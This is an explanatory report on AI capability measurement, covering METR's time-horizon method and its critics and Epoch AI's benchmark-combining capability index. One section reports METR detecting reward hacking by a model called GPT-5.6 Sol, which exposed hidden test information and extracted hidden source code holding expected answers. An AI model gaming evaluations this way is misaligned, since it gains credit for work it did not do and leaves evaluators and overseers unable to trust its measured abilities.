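| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 56 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 289 |

The last column shows how much a model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for GPT-4 fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Most of the new values fall inside the old intervals.

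METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then samples tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval mainly shows how much the estimate might differ if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

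The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, but that doesn't make the models indistinguishable, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both horizons together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single model's horizon. The rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes is about ninety-fold, far larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

The upper end of the interval is poorly constrained for the strongest models. To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing, and it has few that these models fail. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimated time horizon. With 31 such tasks in TH1.1, the bound fell to 2.3 times the estimate. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

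The problem recurred with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

### The correction of March 2026

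The horizons in the table are slightly too high for the recent models. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in its use of regularization, a standard technique that penalizes extreme values when fitting a curve. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A full 20% reduction would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 to 256 minutes, which is still well inside its interval.

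Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the long-run trend was not sensitive to regularization. METR explains that as the task suite saturates, its results depend more on such choices. Judging from the equation, this is probably because a penalty on b flattens the curve, which matters most when the 50% point lies far from the tasks that determine the fit.

A strong model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 15.9 hours if the slope b is 0.55, and 12.7 hours if b is 0.6. Correcting the slope from 0.55 to 0.6 would therefore cut its horizon by a fifth. For a weaker model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, the same correction would cut the horizon only from 1.67 to 1.60 hours. This example illustrates the effect and doesn't reconstruct METR's error, but it matches the pattern METR describes.

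### The longer tasks of November 2026

Better statistics can't make up for a shortage of hard tasks. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. In the meantime, it kept adding new models to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using the existing tasks.

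METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

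Estimated times are especially risky for tasks this long. One successful attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full working week, and a good measurement needs several attempts, so the estimates are hard to check. Halving the human time of every task halves the horizon, so if people could do the long tasks in half the estimated time, a horizon based mainly on those tasks would be about twice as long as it should be.

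Faisal also relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is rounded and second-hand, with no success rate or uncertainty interval, so it is not comparable with the 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The change of task suite also makes the two hard to compare, since a much smaller change in January moved GPT-5's estimate by 55%.

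## What a longer time horizon does and does not show

Critics have objected to nearly every part of the claim that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes means it can do about five hours of a programmer's work. They question whose hours are being measured, whether every doubling of the horizon is the same size, how useful a 50% success rate is, and how closely the tasks resemble a job. Most of the objections concern the level of the horizon, meaning how long a job someone could safely hand to a model, and fewer affect the trend.

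### Whose hours the horizon counts

Many of the human times used to calculate the horizons are experts' estimates rather than measurements. METR usually had about four people attempt each task. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data in October 2026, report that these attempts gave no valid time for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66 tasks), for instance because too few people succeeded. METR used an expert's estimate for those tasks, as it did for 21 tasks in the original suite.

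In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin objects that even the measured times come from too few people. He says each task had around three successful attempts, by engineers METR had recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and argues that results from such a group don't generalise to software engineers at large. He also criticises METR for paying $50 to $100 an hour, because slower workers earned more, which would lengthen the human times and therefore the horizons.

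But METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, which worked in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues say the bonuses encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. That would remove some slow attempts from the record and make the times too short. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

METR's own evidence suggests that the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal code repositories and compared the staff who maintained the code with outside contractors. One issue, a missing-file error that crashed a charting step, took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. Another, adding simple comments to ten Python files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. Across the four tasks that contractors attempted, they were 5 to 18 times slower.

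The researchers also gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and maintainers graded the results as they would a pull request. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. In about 30 runs, no model added the comments correctly.

A time horizon therefore seems to measure how long tasks take someone new to the code. If the same ratios held for Claude Opus 4.5, its 320-minute horizon would correspond to between 18 and 64 minutes of a maintainer's time. This conversion is rough because it relies on only four contractor timings, but it suggests that the sampling error Witkin worries about is smaller than the difference between a newcomer's time and a maintainer's.

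Neither problem changes the trend much if it affects all tasks equally. If every human completion time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found a long-run doubling time of 207 days. At that rate, a tenfold error would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by a little under two years.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious, as Kwa and colleagues found when they repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified. They used annotators' estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who knew the code a little. To check these estimates, they had contractors do some of the tasks. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

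Underestimating how long the easy tasks take people makes weak models look even weaker, because the easy tasks are the ones those models can do. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.2 to 51 minutes, a factor of 43. On METR's own tasks, it rose from 8.6 to 39 minutes, a factor of 4.6. The faulty estimates may not explain the whole difference, but similar errors could affect METR's own results, because many of its task times are now estimates too.

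### Steps of unequal size

Even accurate times might be a poor guide to difficulty. Marcus and Ernest Davis call the time axis arbitrary in their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*. The time people take to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on how long the passage is. They think one could assemble two reasonable sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and have GPT-4 score 50% on both.

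Nguyen and Fithian find that the time humans need for a task is, overall, a good predictor of AI success on METR's software tasks. They also cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a wide range of economically useful tasks, in which the link was weak. The objection by Marcus and Davis is therefore a good reason not to apply METR's horizons to other kinds of work, but it is weaker for software.

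Nguyen and Fithian also dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, and fitted

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = a_j - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here p is the chance that model j completes a task that takes humans time t, a is the model's ability, and b is a slope shared by all models. If f is a straight line, this equation differs from METR's only in that METR gives each model its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead made f a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

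They also fitted a second version, based on item response theory, in which each task has its own difficulty. That difficulty is the value of f for the task's human time, plus a random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. Two tasks that each take people an hour can therefore differ in how hard they are for models.

In both versions, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for task families they had left out of the fitting. Both versions scored better than a straight line on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

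The way METR timed people may be part of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore include as little as two and a half minutes of actual work.

The flat stretch covers most of the models of 2023 and 2024. Kwa and colleagues' estimates on the original suite run as follows:

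| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | 29.0 |
| o1 | 39.2 |

The first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, falls within the range where human time is a weak guide to difficulty, so nearly all the growth from March 2023 until o1 passed 30 minutes took place in that range. It would therefore be wrong to say that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet could handle tasks five times harder than GPT-4 could. For some models in this range, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

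Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR fits the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability instead of its horizon, rescaled to fit METR's units, the points almost exactly matched METR's.

This seems to be because a model's ability estimate draws on its results across the whole suite, from one-second tasks to 30-hour ones, and the flat stretch is only a small part of that range. So METR's chart can be a good record of ability even where its estimates in minutes are unreliable. The objection also matters little for 2025, because the rise from 39 minutes (o1) to 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) on the original suite was entirely above the flat stretch.

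### Success half the time

In May 2026, after METR had put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Mythos at around 16 hours, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not show whether a model performs reliably. He considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI, and says METR has no data at 95% or 99%. Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates his point, since its first published horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

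Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, so the trend up to early 2025 doesn't depend on the choice of 50%. This argument is less convincing for the end of 2025, because Claude Opus 4.5 improved at 50% but barely at 80%.

People fail at these tasks too. Kwa and colleagues applied their calculation to the professionals they had timed and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although the professionals could spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. Even so, it is misleading to compare a model's 50% horizon with a person who never fails.

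Models also tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs of the same model on the same task and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If each run were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right chance of success, about 60% would be. The failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, but the horizon does not show which ones.

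METR's curve can't be used to answer Marcus's question about 99%, either. Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two published horizons gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The 99% figure is hard to believe because o1, a much weaker model, completed practically all of the suite's short tasks, which take people up to 30 seconds. A proper measurement would need many tasks, almost none of them faulty, because no model can honestly score above 95% if one task in 20 is faulty.

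How much reliability a user needs also depends on how easily they can check the work. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, a maintainer took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade an attempt. Suppose a maintainer could fix a bug in 20 minutes but tries a model first. If half the model's attempts are good, the maintainer spends 3.5 minutes checking and has to do the 20-minute fix half the time, for an average of 13.5 minutes. For a 5-minute fix, the same calculation gives 6 minutes, so it would be faster not to use the model.

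### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Marcus and Davis praise the quality of METR's tasks and describe one that takes an expert almost 24 hours. It involves writing a program that processes payments from different time zones in different currencies without counting any of them twice. This requires a lot of difficult code, but whoever does the task is given a 3,000-word specification of what the code should do.

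Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The task environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. In its 2025 announcement, METR noted that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

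A test task can also be easier than real work because its solution is public. Witkin points out that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could match 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time-horizon suite with their published descriptions. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would lengthen the horizons, perhaps more for newer models. The internal issues that Kwa and colleagues tested had never been public, and the models did about as well on them as contractor times predicted. But six tasks (they had split one issue in two) are too few to show whether memorisation lengthened the horizons.

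Transcripts give a better idea of what improved. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that did not work, and o1 only twice. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early or submitting an answer without checking it. So the longer horizon at least partly reflects a better ability to recover from mistakes, which an agent also needs in real work.

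Both old and new models struggled when they got no clear feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length asked the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function and penalized each attempt to get information about it. Models also tended to guess how a piece of software worked and read its documentation only after an error, even when the instructions included its location.

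To test whether such conditions slowed progress, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness" factors. These included whether a task came from real life, whether it used a resource that could run out, and whether an early mistake could do permanent damage. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and each task got one point for every factor present.

Models did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. But success rates improved similarly on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

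Witkin thinks METR should have made performance on the messier half of its tasks the main result, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. That figure is probably low largely because most of the messy tasks are long. Success rates on the short messy tasks rose by 40 percentage points, so models must have passed 30% on those. Kwa and colleagues also chose messiness factors that they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect of messiness.

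The bigger weakness of the analysis is that none of the tasks were very messy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional point of messiness continued to lower the success rate by 8 percentage points, the rate for a task scoring 12 would be about 70 percentage points lower than for the average task. A score of 12 is far outside the data, so this is not a reliable forecast. For the same reason, the similar trend among tasks scoring 8 or less is weak evidence about work that messy.

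Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this sort in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

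These results show that models in late 2026 still had trouble with tasks that depend on judgement. They don't show whether models are improving more slowly at such tasks than at coding, since that would require results from several generations of models. One plausible reason to expect slower improvement is that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

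### Where the suite runs out of tasks

By 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models failed, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so the uncertainty ranges around its estimates had become very wide. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

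Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Kwa and colleagues are also less confident in the human times for METR's longer tasks, because often fewer than half of the human attempts at such a task succeeded.

Even with good timings for longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time beyond about 30 hours. It could flatten again for a stretch, or rise steeply, and a check that assumes a straight line would miss either change. Changing the task suite also makes the trend harder to follow. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1, partly because some older models were no longer available.

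Cheating, meaning reward hacking or using a method that the task forbids, is a further difficulty. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

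METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a bigger difference than the gain from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have constrained the estimate most. The upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

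If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure makes sense for a user who would reject the result, but it may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. How often a model cheats can also depend on the wording of the instructions, so the same model might get a different time horizon with a different prompt.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

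## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

METR's method depends on how long people take to do tasks, and suitable tasks become scarce as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't need these times. It estimates a single number for each model from existing scores on dozens of benchmarks. This is difficult because models of different generations have often not been tested on the same benchmarks.

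Ho, Denain and colleagues published the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Google DeepMind funded the work, and its Gemini models are among those the method ranks.

### Linking models that share no test

Suppose model A took an easy test and a medium one, model B took the medium test and a hard one, and model C took the hard test and a very hard one. A and C have no test in common, but the medium test shows how far B is ahead of A, and the hard test shows how far C is ahead of B. Adding the two gaps gives how far C is ahead of A.

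To add gaps from different tests, one needs a rule that turns scores into distances. Ho and colleagues use a logistic curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here C is the ability of model m and D is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with ability. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can do one can do most of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope.

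METR bases difficulty on how long humans take, while Ho and colleagues estimate it from the models' scores, together with the abilities and slopes. They start with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusts all of these numbers together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit has 253 free parameters, so there are about five scores per parameter. The benchmarks include school mathematics, common-sense questions, video understanding and story writing as well as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the combined score measures general ability, of which coding is one part.

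Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's overall score on a benchmark, because developers often don't publish the answers to each question. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

### Why saturated tests carry little information

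Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The formula gives these scores:

| Model's ability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 27% |
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 180 | 98% |

Going from a capability score of 140 to 150 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 170 to 180 adds 3. On a test of 500 tasks, 3 points is about 15 tasks, so a few broken tasks could hide much of that gain.

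Small errors also matter far more when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. If luck or a lenient test added two percentage points to a model's score, the ability implied by this benchmark would rise by less than one point for a model at 50%, but by more than five for a model at 95%.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the curve, where nearly every model fails a new benchmark and the scores give little information about its difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

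Their fit reduces this problem because it minimises errors in the scores themselves, and on the flat parts of the curve a large change in ability barely changes the predicted score. The estimate therefore depends mostly on tests where the model does neither very well nor very badly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a similar scale but fits the logarithm of the odds of success. In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 98% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 73%, so the result is more sensitive to errors near the ceiling.

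### What a point means

Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The scale's zero and unit therefore have to be chosen by convention. Ho and colleagues give the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same two values to put other indices on a comparable scale.

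On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, so a gap of 0.84 in ability equals 20 ECI points, which puts GPT-4 at 125.0. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale and 1.20 times on the ECI, although both describe the same fit. Because the ratio depends on the scale, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 20% more capable than GPT-4.

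The conversion does not change the ratio between two gaps. The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.25 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on either scale. But these ratios still depend on the logistic curve being the right one, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well.

Comparing scores from different versions of the index can be misleading if the versions use different reference models. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic, which has its own version of the index, set the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, rather than the original model. Ho and colleagues estimate that update at about 133.8 on the ECI. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, the same 20 points cover a smaller difference in ability on its version, and a model that Epoch AI would put at 160 would score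 about 162.4.

One can give the points some practical meaning by comparing them with something else. Ho and colleagues matched their abilities to METR's 50% time horizons, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit the relationship and the rest to check it:

$$\text{horizon in minutes}\approx e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

The correlation was strong, with ability accounting for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). By this formula, the horizon doubles with each gain of about 4.5 ECI points. The doubts about which people's task times METR uses also apply to horizons calculated this way.

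A gap in ECI scores is also easier to understand when compared with the gap between two familiar models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used the ECI to examine 12,668 research papers that had tested language models. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. They compare this with the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

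### Scores from GPT-4 to the end of 2025

The table gives the main record-setting scores, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for reference. The scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's earlier table of results, and those for o1-mini through o3 come from a later one.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | Not given here |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
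| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

On the imaginary benchmark of difficulty 140, GPT-4 would score 19% and Gemini 3 Pro 80%. Their index scores differ by 28 points, far more than the intervals could explain, so the index supports the claim that capability grew a great deal between 2023 and 2025. Determining whether the growth sped up requires comparing yearly rates.

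The order of models with similar scores is less certain. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, and the ten best models that Ho and colleagues scored were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly five ECI points.

No score on this scale marks the point at which a model can code autonomously, because a model could gain several points by improving only at mathematics and visual reasoning.

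### Missing results, best settings and revised scores

Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 19% of the 6,802 possible results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Zhu's data cover 782 models and 64 benchmarks but include less than 8% of the possible results.

The fit ignores missing scores. This doesn't bias the result if the gaps are unrelated to how well a model would have done, but developers choose which results to publish. In Zhu's data, 26% of all scores come from the model's own developer, and the share is 40% on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

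Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. To check for selective reporting and for models tuned to particular tests, they compared benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about three ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference at least that large between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on which benchmark was used to set the scale. This test could therefore miss a modest bias.

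Contamination is more likely to distort the score gaps between models than their ranking. Zhu could test nine of the ten linking benchmarks, and six behaved differently for newer models than for older ones of similar estimated ability, which is consistent with contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking; the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998.

But Zhu used the scale to calculate how fast the price of a given level of capability had fallen, and that calculation depends on how far apart the models are on the scale. Removing the suspect benchmarks roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability under two of the three methods he tried for handling measurement error. Claims about the speed of progress also depend on these distances, so near-perfect agreement on rankings does little to support them.

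Ho and colleagues found more reassuring results when they removed benchmarks at random. Across 100 random selections, the estimated rate of improvement mostly stayed within about a fifth of its usual value. However, random removal is a weaker test because it leaves about the same share of contaminated benchmarks.

When a model has several results on the same test, Ho and colleagues use the highest. This is sensible if the lower results come from a poor prompt or from giving a reasoning model too little computing power. But it also favors models that people test more often, since the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If three equally good settings each have a random error of two percentage points, the highest score will on average be 1.7 points too high.

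The best setting can also differ from test to test, so the index may describe a combination of settings that no user runs at once. Zhu instead treats every published score as a separate observation, which avoids picking the luckiest result but lets weak settings lower a model's score.

Ho and colleagues leave out the many agent scaffolds built for SWE-bench Verified to avoid rewarding specialised tools. Some differences between scaffolds remain in the results they collected from other sources.

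Old scores also change when new results arrive. If a new model's results show that a benchmark was easier than the fit had assumed, the scores of older models that did well on it fall. Epoch AI's tables list o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Differences can be larger: the December 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues convert to 139.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Gringras and Salahshoor give it 142.0 in September 2026. Such a difference can arise without any change to the model, although these two figures may also reflect different reasoning settings. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable when both scores come from the same edition.

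Epoch AI has since also changed the ECI's statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The Bayesian method estimates the range of plausible abilities for all the AI models jointly, so one can calculate the probability that one is ahead of another, which can't be read from two separate intervals.

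### Weighted averages and METR's MCI

Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of models, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests, so anyone with the scores and weights can recompute it without fitting a curve or using a reference model.

The drawback is that replacing a test can change a model's score even when the model is the same. Suppose an index averages two tests equally, and a model scores 90% on one and 40% on the other, for an index of 65. If the publisher replaces the easier test with one on which the model scores 20%, the index falls to 30. The ECI assigns a higher difficulty to a harder test, so adding one should leave the model's estimated ability about the same.

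Artificial Analysis has had to change the tests in its index as models improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one edition and 53 on a later one. Comparing an older model's score on the earlier edition with Astra's score on the later one would underestimate the improvement between the two models.

Averaging also assumes that every question is equally informative, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. A curve fitted under item response theory can assign different abilities to two models with the same share of correct answers, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Neither approach is simply right, and Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state which idea of capability they are using.

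METR now has a model-based score too, called the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues include it in the November 2026 update and explain how they model it in an appendix, separate from their checks on the time horizon. This type of score is attractive for METR because it can use every task in a suite and depends less on the few long tasks that a strong model fails. It would still need some hard tasks, for the same reason that the ECI needs unsaturated benchmarks. A point on the MCI should not be treated as equal to a point on the ECI, because separately fitted scales have units of different sizes unless they are tied to the same reference models.

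### One ability or several

All of these scores reduce a model's abilities to one number, which hides some of the differences between models. Ho and colleagues say that ability is not really one-dimensional and that they assumed a single dimension for simplicity.

A single ability score predicts benchmark results better than one might expect. Together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. One number could not predict performance in coding, mathematics and general knowledge this well if the three were only weakly related.

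Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Height and vocabulary go together among schoolchildren because older children have more of both, but among ten-year-olds height is a poor guide to vocabulary. Similarly, later models have generally had more computing power and better training methods, which would raise even unrelated skills together. The common factor is therefore a good reason to trust the ECI when it places GPT-5 far above GPT-4, but a weaker reason to trust a small difference between two models released in the same month.

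A single capability score predicts some benchmark results poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

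In 2025, Greg Burnham analyzed essentially the same data using principal components analysis, which finds the few underlying patterns that best account for many related measurements. Two patterns explained most of the variation. The first was close to general ability. The second, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

METR's horizons allow another check, because the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted predicts a horizon from general ability alone. Models that are unusually strong at coding should therefore have longer horizons than it predicts. The table below applies the formula to four models, using the ECI of 149.9 that Gringras and Salahshoor give for Claude Opus 4.5 and Ho and colleagues' converted estimates for the other three. The measured horizons are from METR's original suite.

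| Model | General ability (ECI scale) | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Measured horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 141.2 | 46 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 181 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 178 | 289 |

Both Claude models have horizons at least one and a half times as long as predicted, while both OpenAI models have shorter horizons than predicted. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI score, yet Claude's measured horizon is twice as long. On METR's revised suite, it is about one and a half times as long, and neither estimate is precise. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern matches both Burnham's second component and the errors on SWE-bench Verified.

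Todd describes what looks like another case. Anthropic's Mythos appeared to be on trend on the ECI, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch AI's version.

The contrast is poor evidence for that explanation. Epoch AI had not released a score for Mythos, and Todd says in a footnote that the estimate of about 161 he cites was converted from Anthropic's own figures. Converting a score to another scale adds no information about mathematics. A simpler possibility is that the two comparisons measured Mythos against different models. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so a large jump over its own earlier models may only have brought it level with its competitors.

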